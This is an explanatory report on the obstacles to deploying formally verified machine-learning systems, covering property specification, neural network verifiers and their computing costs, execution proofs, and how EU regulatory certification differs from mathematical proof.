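# Barriers to deploying verified machine-learning systems: cost, tools, standards and certification

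## What can be proved about a machine-learning system, and who has to accept the proof

A verified machine-learning system contains a trained model about which someone has proved a stated claim, whereas ordinary practice stops at testing. The claim may be about what the model does, for example that an applicant's gender never changes a loan decision, or about which model produced a given output, for example that a particular refusal came from the model the bank had registered beforehand. Researchers have been producing both kinds of proof for years, but few products rely on either. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest between verification programs and observe that deep-learning systems still largely lack formal guarantees on their behaviour. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review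 of mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of which model ran.

### A trained network is a function

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application, and returns another list, often one score per possible answer. The network computes its output by repeatedly multiplying the numbers by a table of weights, adding constants, and applying a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

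Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of the field, use a toy network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

Suppose someone wants to know whether y₁ is always at least as large as y₂, so that the network never prefers the second answer. A tester tries two inputs and finds that the property holds at both: the outputs are 2 and −4 at (1, 1), and 6 and −16 at (1, −1). Further tests, even a million of them, would establish the property only for the inputs tested. A one-line proof covers every input. Because z₃ and z₄ are ReLU outputs, neither can be negative, so y₁ is never below zero and y₂ is never above it.

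A network with thousands of neurons is too large for anyone to find such an argument by inspection, so a program called a neural network verifier has to search for one, or for an input for which the claim is false.

Networks often don't behave smoothly between tested points, which makes the untested points more worrying. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes the network's reading of a traffic light from red to green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but it is hard to see how a test set of ordinary photographs, however large, would have revealed it.

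Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general form of a provable claim as

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, the precondition P defines a region of inputs, and the postcondition Q states what the output must satisfy there. Together, P and Q are called the property, or specification. The most studied property is local robustness, which requires that changing a given input by less than ε never moves the output by more than δ. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes verification as replacing testing with the yes-or-no question of whether any input in the region violates the property. The answer covers every input in the region but none outside it, so a local robustness proof for one photograph does not show that the network is robust on another.

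### Behaviour and execution

A proof can support a claim about a model's behaviour, that the output stays within certain bounds for every input in a region, or a claim about its execution, that a particular output came from running a particular model on a particular input. *Beyond Training* describes the proof of inference, the usual cryptographic way to prove a claim about execution. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short string that binds the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. Anyone with the commitment, the output and the proof can confirm that those weights produced that output.

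A loan-scoring example shows that neither kind of proof implies the other. Suppose a bank has two models, each with a single layer of weights. Both give one point per thousand euros of income, subtract two points per missed payment, and approve at 30 points or more. The plain model gives gender zero weight, while the biased model subtracts five points if the applicant is a woman. A woman with an income of 36,000 euros and two missed payments scores 36 − 4 = 32 on the plain model, which approves her, and 27 on the biased one, which refuses her.

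Suppose a bank proves that one model's decisions never depend on gender, then uses a different, biased model to reject a woman's application. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the first model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about properties such as fairness, which are no longer guaranteed when the provider substitutes another model. A provider may do this simply because the other model is cheaper. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) warns of a more deliberate version, which it calls model swapping, in which a firm uses different models for different customers.

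Now let the bank commit publicly to the biased model and attach to every letter a proof that the committed model made the decision. The applicant checks her proof and it passes. A discriminating model has refused her, and she holds impeccable evidence that it did. (The proof also takes the input as given. If a clerk typed 26,000 for her income, it would confirm the wrong sum with equal rigour.)

A behaviour proof and an execution proof about the same weights would protect the customer, and the commitment can tie the two together. FairProof is designed for this situation, with the bank proving and the customer checking. The bank proves a form of individual fairness, in which anyone whose non-sensitive data lie within a distance ε of the customer's gets the same decision, whatever their race or gender. This is close enough to local robustness that Yadav and colleagues could reuse a robustness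 algorithm. On *German*, a standard dataset of credit applicants, the system took about 1.17 minutes per customer to produce a proof of 43.5 kilobytes. They tested it only on fully connected ReLU networks and left the commitment step to existing methods.

Later systems handle larger models. *FairZK* (2025) proves the fairness of a secret model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It uses the weights and some aggregate information about the inputs, so its proof applies to the model as a whole and doesn't show which model handled a given application. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves local robustness around one agreed input, for secret committed weights. If that input is an applicant's own file, the distinction between proving behaviour and proving execution narrows, because a proof that the committed model approves everything near her file also shows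 that it approves her file. She can compare that result with her decision letter, which a general fairness proof would not allow her to do.

### Sound, complete, prover, checker

A neural network verifier reports that a property holds, that it fails, or that it could not determine which. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

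The toy network shows how a sound method can be incomplete. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y₁ is 6, so y₁ always stays below 7. A crude method can't prove this because it works out the range of each intermediate value separately. It finds that z₁ and z₂ can each reach 2, which gives an upper bound of 8 for y₁ = z₁ + 3z₂. But z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they never peak together. The method discards that information and has to return "don't know", a result that *FAME* (2026) attributes to bounds that are safe but too loose.

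Of the two properties, soundness matters more to anyone who relies on the answer, and the contest's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues explain that a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses 150, which cancels out fifteen correct ones.

Usually nobody in the contest knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because it can supply a counterexample, a specific input that anyone can run through the network. A tool that reports that the property holds can't supply anything comparable unless it also writes out its reasoning.

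That written-out reasoning is the proof, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats as a mathematical object that a separate, trusted program can check. The party or program that produces the proof is the prover, and the one that examines it is the checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, because it is a large library that runs on several platforms. Checking each proof instead avoids this problem, provided that the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees of its own.

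Cryptographers use the same vocabulary with different meanings, which causes confusion. They call the checker the "verifier". Zhong and colleagues define a proof system as complete if a true statement backed by a valid secret always passes, and sound if no prover with limited computing power can forge a proof of a false statement. Cryptographic soundness therefore depends on assumptions about what attackers can compute, while a neural network verifier's soundness depends on its mathematics and its code. The division of labour between prover and checker is easy to see in the cryptographic case. In Zhong and colleagues' largest experiments, on networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, the prover needed 5 minutes and the checker 10 seconds.

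### Proof and approval

Machine-learning papers often call a proof a certificate and finding one certification, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang do in their subtitle. Regulators use the word differently. EASA's *Article 1* (2018), the EU aviation safety agency's edition of the basic European law on civil aviation, defines certification as the recognition, based on an appropriate assessment and given by issuing a certificate, that a product or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. The law distinguishes this from a declaration, a written statement of compliance that a firm makes on its own responsibility.

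A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of who reads it, whereas certification is a decision by an authority. This report uses "certification" only in that sense from here on. An authority can refuse a product that has a valid proof, for instance because the proved property has little to do with the hazard, and it can approve a product that has test results but no proof.

The maker of an aircraft component that needs a certificate has to persuade an authority before launch, but some products need no outside decision. Creditworthiness assessment is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the duties for that list apply from 2 December 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For most of the list, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*. The recitals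 of the July 2026 amending law on EUR-Lex confirm that biometrics is the exception. A European bank that builds its own credit-scoring model can therefore be the only party that has to accept it under the AI Act before launch.

Five parties have a stake in the proof, and they want different things from it. Some of the legal names below come from the AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*.

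- The developer (in the AI Act, the provider) builds the model and answers for it. Developers may get more use out of a failed proof than a successful one, since a counterexample is a concrete input to debug with. They also need a way to show the result to others without handing over the weights.
- The tool maker writes the verifier or the cryptographic proving software. It gains most from proofs in a format that other people's checkers can read, because then nobody has to take its own code on trust.
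- The assessor examines the evidence and judges whether it supports the claim. An outside assessor that the state has designated for this work is a notified body in the AI Act's terms. Assessors need to know exactly which version of the model the proof covers, and they need a property they can set beside the written requirement and a checker they can run themselves.
- The regulator enforces the rules and, in aviation, issues the certificate. Under the AI Act a market surveillance authority polices products on the market. What a regulator needs most is an argument that this property satisfies that rule, and no verifier produces one.
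- The customer is either the firm that uses the model (the deployer) or the person whom the model scores. A deployer wants to know that the model it bought is the model it is running. The loan applicant wants evidence about her own case, small enough to arrive with the letter, and a checker from someone other than the bank.

One organisation can play several of these parts, as the bank does when it develops, assesses and uses its own model.

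### From property to decision

A team that wants to field a verified system has six jobs, roughly in this order.

1. State the property. Somebody has to turn "does not discriminate" into a P and a Q over the model's actual input fields.
2. Prove it, which means running a verifier on the trained network and deciding what to do if it gives no answer.
3. Carry the proof over to the deployed software. Verifiers usually reason about an idealised network, and the running program rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example of a network that flips its answers in one particular deployment environment.
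4. Show which model ran, to whoever cannot simply look.
5. Obtain approval, from an authority where the law demands one and from the firm's own compliance staff where it does not.
6. Decide whether the result was worth the price. A sensible team will have made a rough estimate before starting on the first job.

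## Writing down the property to be proved

Teams turn to machine learning when nobody can write down the rules for a task, but verifying the result requires written rules. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that a proper specification over the inputs is no easier to write by hand than a program that does the task. A project with ample computing power can therefore stop before anyone runs a verifier, because it has no written property to check.

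### Three families of property

The general form, for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), leaves all the difficulty in P, the condition on the input, and Q, the condition on the output. Local robustness, which lets the output move by at most δ when the input moves by at most ε, fills in the form like this:

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The symbol x̂ stands for one known input, such as a photograph from a test set. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, usually the largest change in any single entry (the L∞ distance). With ε = 1/255, every pixel of an image may shift by up to one brightness step at the same time. For a classifier, the right-hand side usually simplifies to the requirement that the same label keep the highest score.

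Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a geometric property, meaning that it depends only on distances between points and not on what the numbers represent. Local equivalence, which requires two networks, such as a model and its compressed version, to give similar outputs for the same input, is also a geometric property. Someone who knows nothing about the application can write such properties, which probably explains much of their popularity.

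Global properties have to hold for every input, whether or not it is near known data, and many of them compare two inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues call these "hyper-properties". The bank's rule from the loan example is global: for all x and x′, if x and x′ agree in every field except gender, both get the same decision. Monotonicity is also global, for instance the requirement that a higher income never lowers the score.

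Global robustness is hard to specify. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) defines it as requiring any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. Applied to all possible images, this definition rules out every useful classifier, because any image can be turned into any other in steps no larger than ε, and the class could not change at any step. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a more workable version, confidence-based robustness, which lets the class change near the boundary between two classes.

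Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean. They usually require the output to be within a certain range whenever some measurements are within specified ranges. An assessor can compare such a property with a written requirement, but someone who understands the application has to write the property.

### Where engineers could write the property

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware, and then explored neural networks that replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of that name, describes 45 of these networks. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network takes five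 inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the aircraft's nose, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

It returns a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The option with the lowest score is chosen. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

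In words, Property 3 reads: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five

The bounds on θ allow about 3.4 degrees either side of the nose, and a ψ of 3.10 is just short of π, so the aircraft are flying in nearly opposite directions. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

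The numerical version of Property 3 covers far fewer situations than the English version. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, aircraft 1,800 feet apart will meet in less than a second. An intruder 3,000 feet away can also be "directly ahead", but Property 3 doesn't cover it. An assessor who read only the English version would think the proof covered far more than it does.

Engineers can also write the wrong property. Property 2 states that when the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and *Reluplex* reports that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. That judgement may well be right, but an assessor would want to see the reasoning, because people are always tempted to drop a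 requirement that the system has failed.

ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case because it has few inputs, all physical quantities with units, and the engineers already had a table of good answers. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that the aircraft gets the intruder's position from its sensors and from communication with the ground, so the network does not have to recognise anything. The ten original properties were still in the verification contest in 2026.

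### Nobody can define a pedestrian

For a car that must not run over pedestrians, Girard-Satabin and colleagues explain that the property would have to cover any image containing pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle. P would therefore have to be a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

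*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reports that dropping P and checking all possible pixel values always produces counterexamples, such as images without any texture, which experts reject because they are so far from anything seen in practice.

Researchers have mostly settled for local robustness, which covers only small balls around known images. The balls can be very small. In a contest benchmark for indoor robots listed by Ladner and colleagues, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

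Geng and colleagues measured what this substitution loses on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. In one example, the network misreads a training image of a 1 as an 8 after an alteration of distance 0.2. No neighbourhood of that image can therefore be proved robust out to 0.2, yet an ordinary 1 from the test set lies further away. Handwriting varies more than these neighbourhoods allow, so a team could prove robustness around every training image without learning anything about the next digit someone writes.

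They instead define the region by the network's own activity. For each digit, they record which neurons are on and which are off for most training images, then prove that every input with that pattern gets the same label. The provable regions covered up to 84% of the test images. This is a large gain, but the network being checked now helps to define its own specification. At the loosest setting, the pattern for 0 matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and also 20 images of other digits. An assessor would probably also struggle to compare a list of active neurons with a rule about pedestrians.

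Girard-Satabin and colleagues take a different route and include a simulator in the property:

for all s: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

Here s describes a scene, including the weather and the position of each pedestrian, g is the simulator that draws the scene, f is the network, and Φ is the requirement. Φ is easy to write because s already records where the pedestrians are. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned image generator in place of the simulator and acknowledges that this adds a statistical element to the analysis. The proof covers every picture that the simulator or generator can draw, but testing is still needed to establish how closely those pictures resemble a real street.

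### From metres to vectors

Even a team with a clear requirement in metres has to translate it, because networks usually work on rescaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, illustrate this with a toy self-driving car in a cross-wind. The road is 6 metres wide, so a car on the road is within 3 metres of the centre. The position sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres, which means that readings can run from −3.25 to 3.25. Provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step, the car stays on the road if its controller c satisfies

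|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

for every current reading x and previous reading y in that range.

The network takes positions from −4 to 4 metres, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625, and the verifier's query uses that number. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about vectors of such numbers with proofs about the world.

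A mistake in the translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the team later retrains the network with positions rescaled from a range of −3.5 to 3.5 metres but keeps the old limits in the query. The limit 0.90625 now means about 2.84 metres instead of 3.25. The verifier may still report that the property holds, although it has not checked the readings between 2.84 and 3.25 metres, where the car is closest to the edge.

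Yes-or-no fields cause a different problem. Cordeiro and colleagues consider an input that is 0.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no". A query can restrict the value to these two numbers, but each such restriction makes verification take much more computation, so people usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the bank did this with gender, its verifier would have to cover applicants whose gender is 0.97, and might fail to prove a rule that holds for every real applicant.

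A neural network verifier can show that a network obeys the rule about vectors. An interactive theorem prover, in which people write general proofs and a computer checks each step, can show that any controller obeying the rule in metres keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues argue that neither tool is suited to proving that the rule about vectors implies the rule in metres.

### Languages for properties

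Most verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, the query language of the yearly contest. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the property. For Property 3, it would contain the five input ranges and the condition that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If no input satisfies the whole query, the property holds. The person writing the query has to negate the property by hand, and it is easy to make a mistake.

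Cordeiro and colleagues found more serious faults in version 1.0:

- It could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express global properties without special tooling.
- It had no compact notation for images. The one-line robustness formula turned into a couple of thousand lines for an input of 792 numbers.
- It had no formal syntax or semantics. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that verifiers ended up accepting incompatible variants.
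- It could not refer to a dataset, although people often want to state a property around every image in one.

Users got around the limits by changing the network. For an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, they added a connection that copies the inputs into the outputs, because the property related the two. For a power-grid benchmark, they built sines and cosines into the network, because the language had none. Other users merged several networks into one file, and Roy and colleagues object that the team then verifies something different from what it deploys.

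Version 2.0, from May 2026, has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical semantics, all of which Roy and colleagues formalised in the theorem prover Agda. A query can now declare several networks, or the same network twice, so the bank can state its gender rule directly. It can also constrain values inside the network. Authors who want the verifier to treat a network as exact real-number arithmetic must declare its inputs and outputs as "real", and by doing so they accept that the result may not hold for software that rounds. (ONNX, the usual file format for the networks themselves, still has no formal semantics.)

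Some of the old inconveniences remain in version 2.0. A query still describes a counterexample and lists tensor entries one by one, and there is still no construct for loading a dataset. Even so, version 2.0 has been adopted quickly. In the 2026 contest, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track had a 2.0 version, and four of the six in the extended track existed only in 2.0. Tools fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they didn't support.

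Two higher-level languages deal with more of the problem. Cordeiro and colleagues describe CAISAR, which builds on WhyML, an existing typed specification language. A user defines "robust" once and applies it to a named network and dataset, and CAISAR translates the result for many verifiers. Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers, but its specifications include the rescaling step. The car's rule stays in metres, so a road-safety engineer can read it, and the compiler calculates the 0.90625. Vehicle also turns the same specification into a training objective, which pushes the network towards the property without guaranteeing it, and a statement for a theorem prover.

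Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle adds no properties beyond those that its verifier, Marabou, already supports, which means linear constraints. They also say it doesn't easily apply to vision or language, which lack suitable specifications. Better languages would therefore help the ACAS Xu engineers a good deal but would hardly help the pedestrian team, which has no suitable specification to write down.

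### A worked case: dosing an antibiotic

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours. They proved that, in their model of the body, the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit, C_safe, however long treatment lasts. The network is small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its inputs are drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They trained it on data from 50 simulated patients.

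No neural network verifier could prove this requirement directly. It covers every moment of an unlimited course of treatment, and the drug's absorption and elimination follow exponential curves. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on a single dose that would be enough. In their model, a dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which it falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If K is the peak rise per unit of dose for a given patient, and f(c) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration c, the condition is

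for all c: 0 ≤ c ≤ C_safe ⇒ c + K · f(c) ≤ C_safe

Once K is a known number, this is a linear constraint that Marabou can handle. If doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the concentration is still within the limit when the network makes its next decision. The same argument then applies to every later dose. Sirman and colleagues wrote this induction in Rocq, another interactive theorem prover. They stated the condition in Vehicle, for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, and Vehicle passed it to Marabou.

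Sirman and colleagues then had to change the property to suit the solver. Marabou searches for a violation, and violating "at most C_safe" means being strictly above it, but Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. They therefore required the concentration to stay strictly below the limit. The same workaround had turned "the dose is never negative" into "the dose is always positive", so no permitted dose could meet the new condition for a patient already at the limit. To fix this, they split the range. Up to 99% of the limit, the strict condition applies, and above that the dose must be smaller than a tiny ε, which counts as zero. They proved in Rocq that the two parts together imply the original condition. A doctor reading the final specification would find a controller that always gives some drug, because of the solver's limitations rather than any medical need.

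Sirman and colleagues say that training the model, deriving the condition and proving it took a "significant time investment", but they do not give the hours. They expect the time required to limit industrial interest where no safety-critical property is at stake. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, with no certificate to check, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's export could invalidate the whole proof.

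Sirman and colleagues deliberately used a simple model of the body, a single well-mixed volume that absorbs an oral dose. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The property only rules out overdoses, so a controller that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would satisfy the entire specification.

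## Running the verifier: computing cost and limits on size

Once the property is written, the team runs a verifier on it and the trained network. The verifier may return an answer in a fraction of a second or never finish, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to which will happen. In 2025 the best verifier settled every query about an image network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the queries about two networks with fewer than 80,000. Most of the computation comes from neurons that are on for some inputs and off for others within the region the property covers.

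### Bounding and splitting

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the team wants to prove that y never falls below −0.25.

Verifiers start with bound propagation, which carries the input ranges through the network layer by layer. The simplest form, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for each value. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂ is −1, and the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂ is 2, so the computed range for y is −1 to 2, which is too wide to prove the property.

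Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps formulas in place of bare numbers. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative in this region, the first neuron is always on and h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. The second neuron is undecided: it is on for some inputs and off for others. Its graph has a kink, so the program encloses it between straight lines. The upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

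The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This bound is tighter, but still not tight enough.

The next step is branch and bound, which splits the problem on the undecided neuron and bounds each case separately:

1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron is on and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then y = 2x₂, which lies between 0 and 2.
2. If x₁ < x₂, the neuron is off and h₂ = 0. Then y = x₁ + x₂, which also lies between 0 and 2.

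The true range of y is therefore 0 to 2, and the property holds. (Splitting alone would not have been enough. With plain intervals, h₂ still ranges from 0 to 1 in the first case, and the lower bound stays at −1.)

The amount of work depends on how much slack the property leaves. If the team had asked only for y ≥ −0.6, the linear bound would have proved it without any split. If it had asked for y ≥ 0.1, the property would have been false, and trying the input (0, 0) would have shown this at once.

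In a larger network, the verifier repeats the loop. It bounds the output, sets aside every case it can prove, picks another undecided neuron and splits the remaining cases again. Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so k of them can produce 2^k cases. Ten neurons can produce 1,024 cases, and thirty can produce more than a billion. If all 300 neurons in one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks were undecided, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice, the verifier avoids checking most of them individually, because a good bound can prove many cases at once and fixing one neuron often decides others.

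### Two algorithms

α,β-CROWN, the contest winner in both 2025 and 2026, is built around this loop. The α refers to the lower line around an undecided neuron. Many slopes are valid, and the program adjusts them by gradient ascent until the final bound is as tight as it can make it. The β deals with the conditions that splits add, such as x₁ ≥ x₂. A bound computed over the whole square of inputs would ignore such a condition, so the program adds it to the formula with an adjustable weight. All of this runs on a graphics processor, which can bound many cases at once. For smaller networks, as Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general optimisation program that represents each undecided neuron as a yes-or-no variable.

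Marabou, which checked the vancomycin controller, descends from Reluplex and starts by looking for a violation instead. To prove that y stays above −0.25, it looks for values with y ≤ −0.25 that satisfy all the linear equations, at first allowing neurons' outputs not to match their inputs. It might try x₁ = x₂ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives y = −0.5. But an input of 0 to the second neuron must give h₂ = 0, so the program corrects h₂, and the violation disappears. After enough failed repairs, it splits on the neuron, as above, and finds no violation in either case. Delaying the splits saves computation when the repairs succeed. Marabou did not compete in 2025 or 2026, and the strongest entrants now mostly use GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound.

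### What the complexity result says

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but no method can find one, or rule one out, in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP.

One of the contest's test sets shows why verification is hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from random instances of 3-SAT, the standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. A single neuron can detect when a clause fails. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 when the example clause fails and 0 otherwise. Manino's networks have one hidden neuron per clause, plus two per variable to exclude values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast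 on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case and sets no limit on network size. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) infer from it that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but it doesn't imply that threshold. Manino's formulas have up to 100 variables, and in 2025 three verifiers solved all 100 networks built from them.

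Until recently, many people made the stronger claim that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. This claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs time that grows exponentially in n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The argument for exponential time therefore no longer holds. Nobody has proved that verification needs exponential time, or that it doesn't, and the statement about P and NP still holds.

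The refutation came too late to affect the 2026 contest, which ended in July, and it seems unlikely to speed up verifiers soon. A verifier would have to translate the network into logic before using the new algorithm. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and if each multiplication takes roughly a thousand logic gates, the formula has some 13 million variables. Even a method that needed only 2^√n steps for n variables would then take about 2³⁶⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying every on-off pattern of the network's 300 neurons takes 2³⁰⁰. This estimate would not apply to a subexponential method designed directly for networks.

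### From days to two minutes

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017 on the ACAS Xu properties, the problems that started the field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within the time limit of 116 seconds per query. One of the three, nnenum, used no graphics processor. Faster hardware accounts for some of the gain, but hardly for most of it.

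Across the regular track in 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95%. That figure flatters the field a little, since 1,080 of the queries concern tiny sentence classifiers. The results for individual benchmarks, from both tracks, are more useful to a team with a particular network in mind:

| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Queries |
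|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 1,080 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 6 h for the set | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 200 |
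| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 45 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 6 h for the set | 17 | 1 | 18 |

All the results in the table are from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, but 19 of them were wrong under the organisers' second scoring rule.

The contest counts a query as solved if the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 96% of the traffic-sign queries, all with counterexamples. A developer might find these useful, but an assessor would have no proofs to support approving the network for deployment.

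A team with ordinary test images should settle a larger share than the table suggests, because the contest's CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets leave out images that a basic linear bound can already handle. But the tools' developers choose the settings, so a team without their expertise may do worse. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately plain verifier in 2026, partly to show what non-experts could expect. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds and then stops, without any splitting. It came ninth out of thirteen.

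The 2026 contest was larger, with 3,618 queries about 553 networks and a maximum running time of 147.5 hours per tool. The tools ran on rented cloud servers, and most entrants chose one with 32 processor cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came second. The same group's older nnenum came eleventh, although it was entered in far fewer benchmarks. A competitive verifier used to take a research group years to develop, so a shortage of good tools is becoming a weaker excuse for not verifying, although whether to trust a verifier written by an AI is a separate question.

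### Why the size limits disagree

Published size limits range from a few thousand neurons to well over a hundred million parameters. Part of the gap comes from the units, since an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but 13,000 parameters. Part comes from what the verifier computes. Levy and Perl describe a method, Exact Count, that calculates what fraction of a region violates the property. It took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and ran for more than 24 hours on slightly larger ones. A yes-or-no verifier can handle much larger networks because it can stop at the first violation, or as soon as its bounds rule out any violation.

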